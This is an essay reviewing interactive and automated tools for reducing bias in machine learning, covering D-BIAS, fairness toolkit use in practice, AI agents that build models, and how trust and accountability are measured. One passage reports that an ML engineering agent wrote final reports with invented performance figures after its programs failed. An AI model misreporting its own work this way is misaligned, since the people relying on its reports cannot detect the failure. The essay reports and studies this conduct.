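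The smaller gaps in error rates might have a similar cause. Ghai and Mueller say they measure accuracy and F1 against the original outcomes, but they don't specify which outcomes they use for the error rates. Simulated outcomes would be easier to predict for both groups, and a model that makes few errors of any kind can't have a large gap between the groups.

### What if the graph is wrong?

Everything D-BIAS does depends on the graph, and the PC algorithm assumes that no common cause of two columns is missing from the data. Ghai and Mueller deliberately broke this assumption in the hiring data by generating it with a variable for scholastic aptitude and then leaving that variable out. The algorithm produced a false link between test scores and college grades. They could recognise the mistake because they had written the true graph themselves, but a bank or a hospital has no true graph to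 check against. The BIC score wouldn't help much, because a false link of this kind makes the graph fit the data better. Domain knowledge may help, but only if the user thinks of the missing variable.

The regressions are also linear, which may be too simple for many relationships. Ghai and Mueller give this and proxies missing from the data as possible reasons why the tool doesn't always close a gap. Each recalculated column adds some modelling error. If a user weakens an arrow by only 5%, this error can outweigh the edit, and the result may not be what the user intended.

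In the hiring case, part of the gap could return when someone uses the model on new applicants. Ghai and Mueller left the arrow from degree subject to job in place, so a model trained on the edited data can still learn to favour computer scientists. New applicants will arrive with their real degrees, and few of the women will have studied computer science. Ghai and Mueller describe no step for editing new applicants' records.

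The datasets are small as well. Only 12% of the 895 women in the census sample, about 107, are high earners, so estimates of what affects women's incomes rest on few high earners. Ghai and Mueller used 3,000 records to speed up the computation, and they expect every step to slow down as datasets grow. The COMPAS table has seven columns and the hiring table has nine. With many more columns, the graph becomes hard to read, although users can zoom in, hide weak arrows or highlight a single path.

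### Can people read a causal graph?

Before D-BIAS, *Silva* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2020) presented a tool that helps users look for unfairness by showing them a causal graph beside a panel of fairness metrics. A user marks some columns as sensitive, saves them as a group, and sees five metrics for each of three types of model. Silva can help a user find bias but offers no way to correct it, and two participants in its evaluation wanted guidance on what to do next.

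That evaluation had 30 students use both Silva and AIF360, one on the census data and the other on the Berkeley admissions data. Yan and colleagues scored the students from 0 to 1, based on how many real biases they found and how many they wrongly reported. Students averaged 0.63 with Silva and 0.35 with AIF360, and novices did about as well as people who knew some machine learning. This is decent evidence that people can use a causal graph after a short tutorial, but weaker evidence that the graph caused the higher scores, since Silva also had other interactive features that AIF360 lacked. The scoring is also debatable because Yan and colleagues treated the Berkeley data as free of gender bias, whereas Bhadane and colleagues concluded that those data can't show whether there was any.

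In *Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning Fairness Assessment Systems*, Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski (2021) went back to the activity logs and found that students had spent more time on the causal graph than on any other part of Silva. It took up about a third of a 20-minute session with the Berkeley data, though this varied greatly between students. Some students struggled, and one was surprised to see different metrics move in different directions.

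Bank staff also seem able to use a causal graph. For *Towards Responsible AI*, Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) held workshops with loan officers and data scientists at an Italian bank, then built FairHIL, an interface with a causal graph as its main view. The 17 employees who tested it found the graph intuitive, but five of the eight loan officers had trouble with the idea of a "target" (the outcome the model predicts), and four with "sensitive features". Another loan officer thought the graph confirmed an existing belief that age mattered more than gender or citizenship. That is reasonable if the graph is correct, but users could be just as reassured by an incorrect graph.

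During one of the workshops, a loan officer asked whether users could remove gender from the graph. FairHIL doesn't allow this because Nakao and colleagues decided not to cover mitigation, but D-BIAS offers almost exactly what the loan officer wanted.

### Other designs

Mueller's laboratory has since turned D-BIAS into a multiplayer game. In *FairPlay* (Behzad, Singh and colleagues, 2025), groups of five played an employer, a manager, a co-worker, a union representative and a hiring agency. The players took turns adjusting the strength of arrows in the hiring graph until they all agreed to stop. They couldn't add, delete or reverse arrows, and they started from a graph that Ghai and Mueller had already corrected, so the game didn't test whether a group can spot a wrong arrow.

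All four groups reached agreement in two to five rounds. Accuracy fell from 76% to 69% in one group and to 63% in the other three. Both figures are below the accuracy of about 78% that a model could get on this dataset by rejecting every applicant. The players couldn't see the drop because Behzad and colleagues hid accuracy and the fairness metrics to keep the screen simple. Agreement among players also doesn't establish fairness. In three of the games, the manager's assigned preferences included white and male applicants, and under the rules those preferences counted as much as the union representative's.

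Other designs give the user a different or smaller role. *Interventional Fairness* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) also uses causal reasoning to correct training data, but treats this as a database repair problem instead of asking a user to edit a graph. *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2025) leaves the data unchanged and lets users choose among finished models, much as Fairkit-learn does. It also groups the models by which variables they rely on most, so a lender could avoid a group that relies heavily on marital status. This tool has no causal graph, so users can't be misled by a wrong arrow. But they can only choose from the models on offer, and can't cut the path from gender to marital status while keeping the one from hours to income.

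## How automated are fairness toolkits in practice?

AIF360 and Fairlearn, the usual examples of automated mitigation, automate only the correction itself. Reweighing, for example, calculates its weights automatically once a developer has entered the settings. The developer still has to choose the protected attribute, the groups, the metric, the algorithm and how much accuracy to give up, and somebody then has to decide whether to use the model.

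### How each choice changes the result

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces code from a project on the software-sharing site GitHub that calls AIF360's reweighing method. The developer had to specify which groups were "privileged" and which "unprivileged", a choice that can matter a lot. In the earlier hiring example, reweighing by sex brought men and women to the same rate. Suppose half the women were under 45, and the firm hired ten of them but only two of the older women.

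| | Hired | Original rate | Weighted rate after reweighing by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 45 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 68% |
| Women 45 and over | 2 of 20 | 10% | 19% |
| All women | 12 of 40 | 30% | 48% |
| All men | 36 of 60 | 60% | 48% |

A metric that compares men with women would now show no gap, although older women are still far behind everyone else. If the developer had defined the groups by age as well as sex, the same algorithm would have brought each group to 48%.

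The choice of metric affects how many predictions are wrong. In *FairAgent*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two mitigation methods on census incomes, aiming each time for a gap between groups of about 5 percentage points. They ran each method with five language models, which help set up the training. In all ten comparisons, the trained model was 0.3 to 3 percentage points less accurate when it had to satisfy demographic parity than when it had to satisfy equalised odds, which means up to about 30 more wrong predictions per 1,000 people. This is expected because recorded incomes differ between groups, and demographic parity forces the predictions to depart from the records.

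The same tests show how trying only one algorithm can mislead a developer. In predicting which law students would pass the bar exam, adversarial debiasing was 72.5% accurate with one of the five language models. Training under a fairness constraint was 90.0% accurate, with almost the same gap between groups. The two methods were within a percentage point of each other with the other four models, so the low score probably reflects a training run that went wrong. A developer who saw only that run might well have concluded that fairness would reduce accuracy too much.

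Many algorithms also have a setting for how strongly to correct bias. Das and colleagues describe a credit-scoring project that runs AIF360's prejudice remover at eight strengths, from 1 to 150. A script can try all eight and plot the results, as Fairkit-learn does for finished models, but it can't determine how many extra bad loans a bank should accept for a smaller gap between groups.

Whether to deploy the model is a separate decision again. No setting in a toolkit could have told Amsterdam to scrap its welfare-fraud model.

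### How practitioners handle the choices

Early studies of fairness toolkits in industry found that practitioners had many problems before they even chose a metric. In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) used interviews, focus groups and a survey to compare six toolkits with practitioners' needs. They reported compatibility problems, poor integration with other tools, inadequate documentation and a demand for more complex algorithms.

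Deng and colleagues asked practitioners to think aloud while using toolkits, then ran an anonymous survey to see whether the findings held more widely. According to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), the 11 people the team interviewed wanted toolkits to include better teaching material on fairness concepts. This request is reasonable, since the toolkits offer dozens of metrics and leave the user to pick one.

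Toolkits also influence the people who use them. For *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) surveyed and interviewed 20 practitioners who made critical decisions in a simulated scenario with the help of two fairness toolkits, Aequitas and Google's Fairness Indicators. The toolkits strongly affected the practitioners' decisions, but the way they presented fairness results needed much improvement. If toolkits have this effect, the people who design their charts and default settings also influence decisions. Das and colleagues class both toolkits as tools for detecting bias, not correcting it, so the finding is about the influence of measurements and may not apply to mitigation algorithms.

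In *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners with varied backgrounds to develop a model, and compared how they worked, both between people and for the same person under different conditions. They call toolkits a double-edged sword because a toolkit can prompt developers to think about harms they would otherwise have missed, but can also encourage them to run only the checks it offers. The effect depended largely on the person and the organisation, so it is hard to predict what a toolkit will do in any given firm. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn and Gadiraju, 2025) found no common standard in what developers worry about or what they do about it, and found some of their practices questionable.

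All of these studies are fairly small. Their participants also presumably knew that they were expected to care about fairness, so everyday practice may be worse. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people at a large South American software company in June and July 2024. The interviewees worked on four AI projects, including a sign-language translator and a facial recognition system. Fairness testing was mostly improvised. Data scientists and programmers did most of it, and the company's professional testers had only a small part.

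Interviewees described using accuracy, precision and recall (the share of true cases that a model finds) to check for bias. These figures can't show a gap between groups when they are computed over everyone at once, and one interviewee pointed out that accuracy can mislead when the data are unbalanced. Their specialised tools were mainly generative models, which they used to create examples of under-represented people. They complained of too little time, too little diverse data and a lack of purpose-built tools. These teams had many decisions to make about fairness and hardly any automation to help them. However, they came from only one company, and their projects used images and text, whereas most of the methods in AIF360 suit tables of records.

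### How often do projects run the mitigation?

Public code can show what developers do when they aren't being studied. For *Fairness Set and Forgotten* (October 2025), Cannavale, Voria and colleagues searched GitHub for Python projects that import one of seven fairness toolkits. They found 1,096 candidates and classified each one by hand. A quarter were code for reproducing research, and nearly another quarter were teaching material. Only 31 looked like practical machine learning projects, and they kept 20 of these after removing copies and unsuitable cases.

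The latest versions of those 20 projects contain 106 calls to a fairness toolkit. Of these, 99 are for measuring or displaying bias and seven are for correcting it. So most of these developers use a "bias mitigation toolkit" to measure bias, and what happens after that is up to them.

In the project histories, developers usually added metrics early, often in the first commit (a saved change to the code), and then left them unchanged. Mitigation appeared in only four projects, one to two years after the corresponding metrics. Metric code lasted a median of about 620 days, compared with 140 for mitigation code. Part of that difference is probably an artefact, because code added later could be observed for less time. But developers removed two of the mitigation methods within a month, which looks more like an experiment than a lasting correction.

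Cannavale and colleagues suggest several reasons for the imbalance. Mitigation can reduce accuracy or have side effects, while computing a metric doesn't change the model. Some developers may also prefer to write their own corrections, which this search would miss. The search would also miss calls to functions that developers renamed on import.

These 20 projects may not represent serious development well. Ten of them have their first and last commits between September and December 2024, and two of those ten have the same course code in their names, so some are probably student assignments. Companies also keep much of their code private. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of recent research, gives a more favourable account. It finds that since 2023 practitioners have been adopting fairness toolkits and adapting them to their daily work, and that many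 say the toolkits make it easier to start working on fairness. It also finds that firms often use the toolkits for audits. This fits the GitHub pattern rather well, since auditors measure bias and leave others to correct it.

Das and colleagues searched GitHub in the same month, March 2025, for 13 fairness libraries. They kept 204 of 1,885 candidate repositories, many more than Cannavale and colleagues did, largely because they included projects whose purpose was learning. They found 13 types of mitigation algorithm among the projects that tackled practical problems, and growing use of both detection and mitigation. Their count of projects is generous, though. One project they describe uses Fairness Indicators only for a data-conversion function that, as they acknowledge, has no effect on fairness.

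Das and colleagues collected 4,212 issue reports and comments from the libraries' GitHub pages, which are more useful for the question of automation. Besides reporting bugs and installation problems, people asked which method to use and struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own case. They also had trouble checking the outcome after applying a correction, so an algorithm can run without an error and still leave the developer unsure whether it helped.

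*What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) looked at 50 fairness tools on GitHub and found that some are much better maintained than others. If a team builds on a poorly maintained tool, its fairness checks may stop working when other software is updated.

### Can an AI agent make the choices?

Some software now makes or proposes these choices itself. In Dai and colleagues' FairAgent, a user uploads a dataset and a language model suggests which column to predict and which attributes to protect. The system also proposes a fairness metric and a mitigation method. It then trains an ordinary model for comparison and a fairer one, which it adjusts until the gap is close to the user's target. The user can override the suggestions at each stage.

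Dai and colleagues set FairAgent a target gap between groups of 5 points, plus or minus 1, and all 40 results fell within that range. This is good evidence that software can tune a model to a given gap. The researchers did not test whether the suggested attribute or metric was sensible. Both datasets are standard in fairness research, so the language models' training data probably included many papers that name the usual protected attributes. A hospital's own records would be a harder test. Dai and colleagues say that the system saves time and makes expertise unnecessary, but their experiments measured only accuracy and the gaps between groups, and involved no users.

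FairAgent at least starts from the assumption that the user cares about fairness. More general agents take a dataset and a plain-language request and write the whole program. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, tested two of them, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero. The task was to train a model that recognises malignant skin lesions from photographs, using about 17,000 images labelled by skin tone. Richter and colleagues wrote four versions of the request:

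1. The first came from an imaginary dermatologist and did not mention fairness.
2. The second added an instruction to be fair towards skin tone.
3. The third named a metric, the gap in AUC between light and dark skin. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.
4. The fourth also suggested methods, including reweighting.

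Each agent ran seven times on each version. Richter and colleagues then tested the resulting models on 656 other images and compared the models with three expert-written programs and the judgements of a panel of dermatologists.

AIDE's programs never used the skin-tone column with the first two requests, and a general instruction to be fair had no visible effect on how they handled fairness. Three of the seven programs measured the gap and tried to reduce it when the request named the metric, and all seven did when it suggested methods. MLZero was less responsive. Even with the most detailed request, only two of its seven programs reweighted the images by skin tone.

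None of this made the models fairer. Every agent-written program scored at least 10 points below the dermatologists on AUC and had a much larger gap than the best expert program. On images of the darkest skin, the models often performed close to chance. Giving those images more weight doesn't help much if the model can't tell the lesions apart. The experts instead chose the version of the model that did best on whichever was worse, overall performance or the gap, but nobody had suggested this approach to the agents.

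Both agents ran on OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1, which are well behind those available in late 2026, so a current agent might do much better. But the request was also part of the problem, because someone had to know that skin tone mattered and say so in technical terms. A dermatologist with no training in machine learning may not be able to do that. Richter and colleagues call this a "responsibility gap", in which the user is supposed to oversee a program whose design they never saw.

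Language models also make fairness choices without being asked. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, gave ten models 350 prompts asking for prediction programs, on subjects such as credit, employee performance and reoffending. Each prompt listed the available columns and let the model choose which to use. The programs used sensitive attributes such as race and sex in about 88% of cases. The models could leave columns out. Llama 3.3, for example, used 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of irrelevant ones such as favourite colour.

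Bui and colleagues treat the use of a protected attribute as bias. This is debatable, since deleting the attribute seldom removes discrimination. However, every program in the sample they checked by hand used the attribute as an ordinary predictor, with no step to measure or correct unfairness. A bank that ran such a program could be using race to set credit scores without anyone there having decided to.

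*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes an audit of hiring software in which language-model agents write synthetic CVs and can flag possible bias, but a fixed statistical program computes the fairness metrics. This prevents the agents from inventing a metric or a result, though the people who wrote the program still chose which metrics it computes.

### Who can see the choices?

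The table compares who makes each choice in three arrangements. The last column is for AIDE when the request did not mention fairness.

| Choice | AIF360 or Fairlearn | FairAgent | AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute and groups | Developer | Language model suggests, user can override | Nobody |
| Fairness metric | Developer | System suggests, user can override | Nobody |
| Mitigation algorithm | Developer | System suggests, user can override | Nobody |
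| Fairness against accuracy | Developer | User sets the gap, software looks for the highest accuracy | Agent looks for the best predictions |
| Whether to deploy | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation |

More automation moves decisions from the developer to the software, and with a general agent some of those decisions disappear. People still decide whether to deploy at every level of automation, but they may know very little about the earlier decisions.

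With AIF360 or Fairlearn, anyone who can read the code can find out which groups the developer compared and which algorithm they ran. The reasons are much harder to find. Cannavale and colleagues examined the messages attached to 128 commits that changed how a project used a fairness toolkit. Developers seldom explained why they had picked a metric, a threshold or a method, and a typical message was "Add files via upload". A manager or a rejected applicant would learn even less, since they are unlikely to see the code at all. (Whether a fuller log would make anyone answerable is a separate question.)

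FairAgent shows its suggestions on the screen, so the user can object to them, but someone who doesn't know what equalised odds means will probably accept them. AIDE gives the user a program and sometimes a written report, and the report can be false. In some of the runs by Richter and colleagues, a bug stopped all of the agent's programs from running successfully, but the agent still produced final reports with made-up performance figures. Richter and colleagues inspected the runs, found the fault and repaired the software, but a dermatologist who had only the report would have had no reason to doubt it.

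## How are trust, accountability and agency measured?

Researchers measure trust in AI mainly with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on the subject use them. A questionnaire can accurately record a person's trust without showing whether that trust is justified. For example, a dermatologist who believed one of AIDE's made-up performance reports would probably give the agent a high score, even though the trust would be misplaced.

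The evidence for D-BIAS also comes from a questionnaire. Ghai and Mueller had ten people try D-BIAS and a one-click automated tool built for the comparison. After using each tool, they answered 13 questions on five-point scales.

| Quality | Questions | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3 | Research on trust in organisations and online shops | "I will be able to rely on this system for identifying and debiasing data" |
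| Accountability | 2 | Two earlier studies of machine learning | Whether credit or blame belongs to the system or to "my input" |
| Interpretability | 3 | A scale for trust in computers | "I understand how the data was debiased?" |
| Usability | 3 | System Usability Scale (SUS) | "I thought the system was easy to use" |
| Workload | 2 | NASA-TLX | "How mentally demanding was the task?" |

Agency has no questions of its own, although giving users control is one of the main reasons for building such a tool.

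### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, where the agent can be a person or a machine. This is the most common definition in research on trust in AI. The *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*, which accompany a survey of about 80 studies, list eleven definitions, but only 24 of the studies used any of them, so the rest presumably didn't define trust.

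Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs to attitudes, intentions and behaviour, in which trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. A loan officer may believe that a tool has caught errors before, feel confident in it (trust), plan to accept its next correction, and then accept it (reliance). Trust and reliance do not always match. An officer with 200 files to clear may accept corrections from a tool they distrust, and another may trust a tool but not use it because it takes too long to start.

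The definition's mention of vulnerability poses a problem for laboratory studies. A bank that uses a bad correction could lose money or face a lawsuit, but the D-BIAS participants were volunteers correcting a standard census dataset and lost nothing if the correction was poor. Their answers are perhaps better read as predictions of how much they would trust the tool if they had something to lose.

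### What the trust questionnaires contain

The trust questions for D-BIAS draw on the work of D. Harrison McKnight. *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce* (McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar, 2002) studied shoppers who hesitated to buy from online vendors. McKnight's framework covers both beliefs that the other party is capable, benevolent and honest, and intentions to depend on it.

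Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, had already adapted this framework for people teaching a model to predict incomes. They added predictability to the beliefs, wrote one question for each of the four resulting beliefs, and added four questions about intentions. One question, scored in reverse, was whether using the system's predictions "will harm customers' interest". The eight questions had a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to different questions move together, of 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. That is high, but answers can also move together because people simply like the system.

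Ghai and Mueller reduced the trust measure to three questions for D-BIAS and did not report Cronbach's alpha. Scharowski and colleagues warn that any change to a questionnaire can alter what it measures, and that researchers rarely check. Using questions about shops to measure trust in software is a large change. A shop can have good or bad intentions towards a customer, but it is hard to know what users mean when they agree that "Smart (AI) technology cares about our well-being", an item in *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* (2025), and they may be rating the company that made the technology.

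In 2000, Madsen and Gregor published a scale designed to measure trust in computers. It has 25 statements in five groups: perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. A typical reliability statement is "The system analyzes problems consistently." The faith group includes "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself." Agreeing with that statement raises the trust score, but would be worrying in someone whose job is to catch a tool's mistakes. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust* calls the emotional parts of the scale the strongest indicators of trust, and adds that nobody has reported a full validation.

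Ghai and Mueller based their interpretability questions on this trust scale. That is reasonable for the understandability group, but one of their three questions was whether users were satisfied with the tool's "insights and results", and a person can be satisfied with a result they don't understand. The trust and interpretability scores are not two independent findings in favour of a tool, since a user who enjoyed using it might give high marks on both.

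A third scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, is the most popular in AI research. It has seven positive statements, such as "The system is dependable", and five negative ones, such as "I am wary of the system", each rated from 1 to 7. Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposites, so many researchers reverse the negative ratings and average all twelve. Someone who is confident in the system but also wary of it, and answers 6 to everything, then scores 4.3. Someone with no opinion who answers 4 throughout scores 4.0. The average therefore barely separates a person who seems like a good overseer from one who may not have been paying attention.

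Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 people, who watched and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Scoring trust and distrust separately worked better than using a single scale from distrust to trust, which did not fit the answers. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) noted that the scale's developers tested single words, then published full statements without reporting how they got from one to the other. However, McGrath, Lack and colleagues judged the scale valid and reliable in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), after two studies with a range of AI applications. Despite its faults, the scale has had far more testing than a set of three questions written for one study.

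### Reliance and calibrated trust

Researchers can also observe what people do. One common measure, the switch ratio, is how often people change their answer after seeing the system's recommendation. It avoids vague questions, but a high ratio could come from trust, haste or lack of confidence. A comparable test for a mitigation tool might be whether users inspect the corrected data before they download it. Ghai and Mueller asked participants whether they would rely on D-BIAS but reported no test of this kind.

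Whether someone's trust in a system and reliance on it are appropriate depends on how well the system works. Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. They give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

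Suppose a tool that reviews loan decisions is right 60% of the time, and a reviewer working alone is right 75% of the time. If the reviewer follows the tool in a share *r* of cases, chosen at random, the share of correct decisions is:

$$0.60\,r + 0.75\,(1-r)$$

If a tool is right in 60% of cases and a reviewer working alone is right in 75%, a reviewer who follows the tool in a random 20% of cases will get 72% of decisions right. A friendlier design might persuade the same reviewer to follow the tool in 80% of cases, which would probably raise the trust score but would lower the share of correct decisions to 63%. For a novice who is right only half the time, the same change would raise that share from 52% to 58%. A reviewer who could tell when the tool was wrong would do best, but a general question about trust doesn't measure that skill.

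Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution, which is how far it changes when the system's ability changes, and its specificity, which is whether it attaches to particular parts of the system. A D-BIAS user could sensibly trust its calculation of fairness metrics but doubt half its causal arrows, and a question about trust in "this system" would merge the two opinions.

In a study by Ghai, Liao and colleagues, explanations helped people's trust ratings follow the model's accuracy. Participants taught an early model that ended up about 64% accurate and a later one that was about 80% accurate. Those who saw the model's predictions with explanations gave the early model an average trust rating of 2.42 out of 5 and the later one 2.99. Among those who saw predictions without explanations, the average fell from 3.83 to 2.71, even though the later model was more accurate. But the explanations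 also made people who knew little about the task more likely to agree with wrong predictions, a problem that the ratings alone would not have revealed. Each group had only 12 people, so these results are rough.

Calibration of trust is harder to judge for bias mitigation than for income prediction, because there may be no agreed right answer. In the D-BIAS study, the one-click tool's results were set to match the best that D-BIAS could achieve. If only performance counted, the two tools would deserve equal trust, and users would be wrong to rate them differently. Lee and See also accept a system's process and purpose as grounds for trust, so a user could be justified in placing more trust in a tool whose workings are visible. That justification is weaker if the causal graph is wrong, and the trust questions don't measure whether users noticed errors in it.

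### Accountability and the "credit/blame" question

In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. At a bank, the actor could be the head of lending and the forum a regulator that can fine the bank.

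A researcher would check whether such a relationship exists by looking at job descriptions, complaint procedures and what happened after the last serious mistake. Asking the person who uses the system how they feel would reveal little about it.

The D-BIAS study asked participants to complete the sentence "The credit/blame for mitigating bias effectively is totally due to", with answers from 1 ("System's capability") to 5 ("My input to the system"). This measures how responsible participants felt, but not whether they had to explain their decisions to anyone or face consequences. A manager who approves a one-click correction and has to defend it to a regulator is accountable, but could truthfully answer 1.

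The comparison between the tools makes the problem worse, because their designs almost determine the result. In the one-click tool, participants chose the data, the outcome and the protected attribute, then pressed "Check bias" and "Debias & Evaluate". The second button had no real algorithm behind it. Ghai and Mueller had imagined one and added a short delay to make it convincing. Participants had almost no input to take credit for, so an accurate answer would be close to 1. In D-BIAS they corrected the graph and chose which arrows to cut, so an accurate answer would be much higher.

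The wording also combines credit and blame, although people may be quicker to claim credit than to accept blame. It implies that the mitigation was effective, so it is unclear what anyone would be blamed for. The scale covers only two parties and leaves out the tool's designers, the employer and whoever collected the data. A rating of 3 could mean that both parties deserve credit or that neither does.

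Ghai and Mueller cite two studies as the basis for their accountability questions, but neither is mainly about accountability. The income study by Ghai, Liao and colleagues used a survey to measure trust, satisfaction and workload. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,150 users of a drawing game, and its main findings are about how well people felt they understood the system and how capable they thought it was.

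There is still a decent case for asking the question. It is usually unfair to hold people responsible for something they couldn't influence, so it is hard to blame users when a tool leaves them nothing to decide. The answers indicate whether users recognise their own influence. D-BIAS draws the first graph and rewrites the data by itself, so users might have felt that the software had done all the important work. Some participants told the researchers that they felt more accountable because they had a choice to make. People who feel this way may also take more care and be readier to explain themselves later, though a five-point scale can't show that they do.

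A better test would give the one-click user real choices, such as which algorithm to run, and would ask about credit and blame separately, including after a correction that had gone wrong. It could also ask participants to justify their edits to someone with the power to reject them. Ghai and Mueller come closer to Bovens's idea of accountability when they suggest checking the system's logs and holding users responsible for their actions. D-BIAS can show deleted arrows as dotted lines and highlight the columns they affected, which is useful evidence if an organisation has a forum to review it.

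### Real and perceived control

The "credit/blame" question is arguably a better measure of perceived agency than of accountability, because it is about how much the user's input mattered. The D-BIAS study's only other evidence on agency is participants' comments, such as "It feels like I have a say". These comments are useful, but they describe a feeling of control, which a tool can produce without giving users actual control.

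In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated real control from perceived control. In one experiment, people corrected a simulated system that detected objects in images. The researchers led some of them to believe that their corrections were changing the system. It never changed, so nobody had real control and only their belief in it varied. People can also influence a system without noticing, for example when a recommendation system adjusts to what they click on.

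A researcher can measure a person's real control over a system by running it with and without their input and comparing the results. Suppose a loan officer's edits change 40 of 1,000 decisions, 30 in the direction the officer wanted and 10 in the other. The officer has some control, but it is limited and not very precise. A study of agency needs this comparison to measure actual control and a questionnaire to measure whether the officer felt in charge.

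When a user weakens an arrow in D-BIAS, the arrow on the screen gets thinner in proportion (Ghai, 2023, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*). The screen would show a successful edit even if the change was so small that modelling error outweighed it in the data.

The range of choices users have matters, as well as the effect of those choices. For example, a user may have precise control over every arrow in a graph but no say over which groups the firm compares or whether it uses the model.

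### Usability and workload

The System Usability Scale (SUS) is a ten-item questionnaire that John Brooke published in 1996 as a "quick and dirty" measure. Users rate statements about ease of use, complexity and confidence, and a formula converts their answers to a score from 0 to 100. Ghai and Mueller used three of the ten items. One was about whether the user would need a technical person's help, which is important for a tool that a loan officer might have to run alone. Three items can show which of two tools the same people found easier, but the result isn't comparable with published SUS scores. The scale also doesn't measure the quality of the correction, so the one-click tool could score just as well if it made the data worse.

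The full NASA-TLX covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Ghai and Mueller kept mental demand and effort but dropped frustration, which might have distinguished users absorbed in a hard problem from users struggling with the interface.

A high workload score is usually a bad sign, but in this field it can mean that people are thinking. Weerts and colleagues recommended adding friction to encourage such thought. In the income study by Ghai, Liao and colleagues, explanations increased workload only for participants with some experience of AI, possibly because they examined the explanations more carefully. The workload scores for D-BIAS are harder to interpret because participants had to complete five set tasks, including directing arrows and finding proxies, so their ratings may reflect the tasks as well as the tool.

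### Operators and the people affected

All 13 D-BIAS questions concern the operator, the person who runs the tool. SUS and NASA-TLX always concern the operator too, because nobody else performs the task. A rejected applicant may not know the tool exists. Researchers can ask either operators or applicants about trust, and the answers could easily differ. For example, the time a system saves may lead a loan officer to trust it and an applicant to distrust it. Accountability in Bovens's sense involves both groups, because an applicant's complaint can oblige the lender to explain itself.

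Questionnaires on perceived fairness are mostly meant for people affected by a decision. They often separate informational fairness (whether people think they were told enough), procedural fairness (whether the process seems right) and an overall judgement. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* describes a survey of Bangladeshi university students about five everyday cases, including ride-sharing, beauty filters and targeted advertising. It also covers what kinds of transparency and control users expect, which is a question about agency. No one affected by a decision was asked this in the D-BIAS study.

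A high perceived-fairness score is weak evidence that a system is fair. The same source cites research in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when the outcome favoured them, even if the researchers had described it as biased against certain groups. If people who get a loan rate the process 4 out of 5 on average and people who don't rate it 2, a lender that approves 70% of applicants will score 3.4 and one that approves 40% will score 2.8, even if both lenders treat applicants identically. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing ratings separately for approved and rejected applicants.

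The average could also hide a real improvement. Reweighing and D-BIAS are designed to keep the total number of favourable outcomes in the training data about the same while changing who receives them. If the lender's decisions followed that pattern, some women's scores would rise from 2 to 4, a similar number of men's would fall from 4 to 2, and the average would hardly change.

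## What did direct comparisons of the tools find?

Very few researchers have given the same people both an interactive mitigation tool and an automated one and asked for their opinion of each. Ghai and Mueller did this with D-BIAS, and theirs appears to be the only such comparison that measured trust. Other researchers have compared fairness tools by how much bias users find or how fair a model users choose, which helps show whether trust in a tool would be deserved.

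### The D-BIAS user study

Ghai and Mueller recruited eight graduate students and two software engineers, aged 24 to 36. Most had studied computer science, and they had no background in algorithmic fairness. Eight of the ten generally trusted AI. They were unpaid volunteers who took part remotely, on their own computers, with a moderator available to help.

Each participant used both D-BIAS and the one-click tool, in random order. For each tool, they had a short tutorial on the hiring data and some time to explore before trying to find and reduce bias in the census data. With D-BIAS, they also completed five set tasks: generating the causal graph, directing the undirected links, checking for bias on a given attribute, finding proxies and correcting the data. After each tool, they answered the 13 five-point questions.

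People rated D-BIAS higher on trust, accountability and interpretability, but found the one-click tool easier to use and less mentally demanding. All five differences had a p value below 0.05, meaning that differences this large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty if people really rated the tools the same. Ghai and Mueller show the average ratings only in a chart and don't give the size of the differences in the text.

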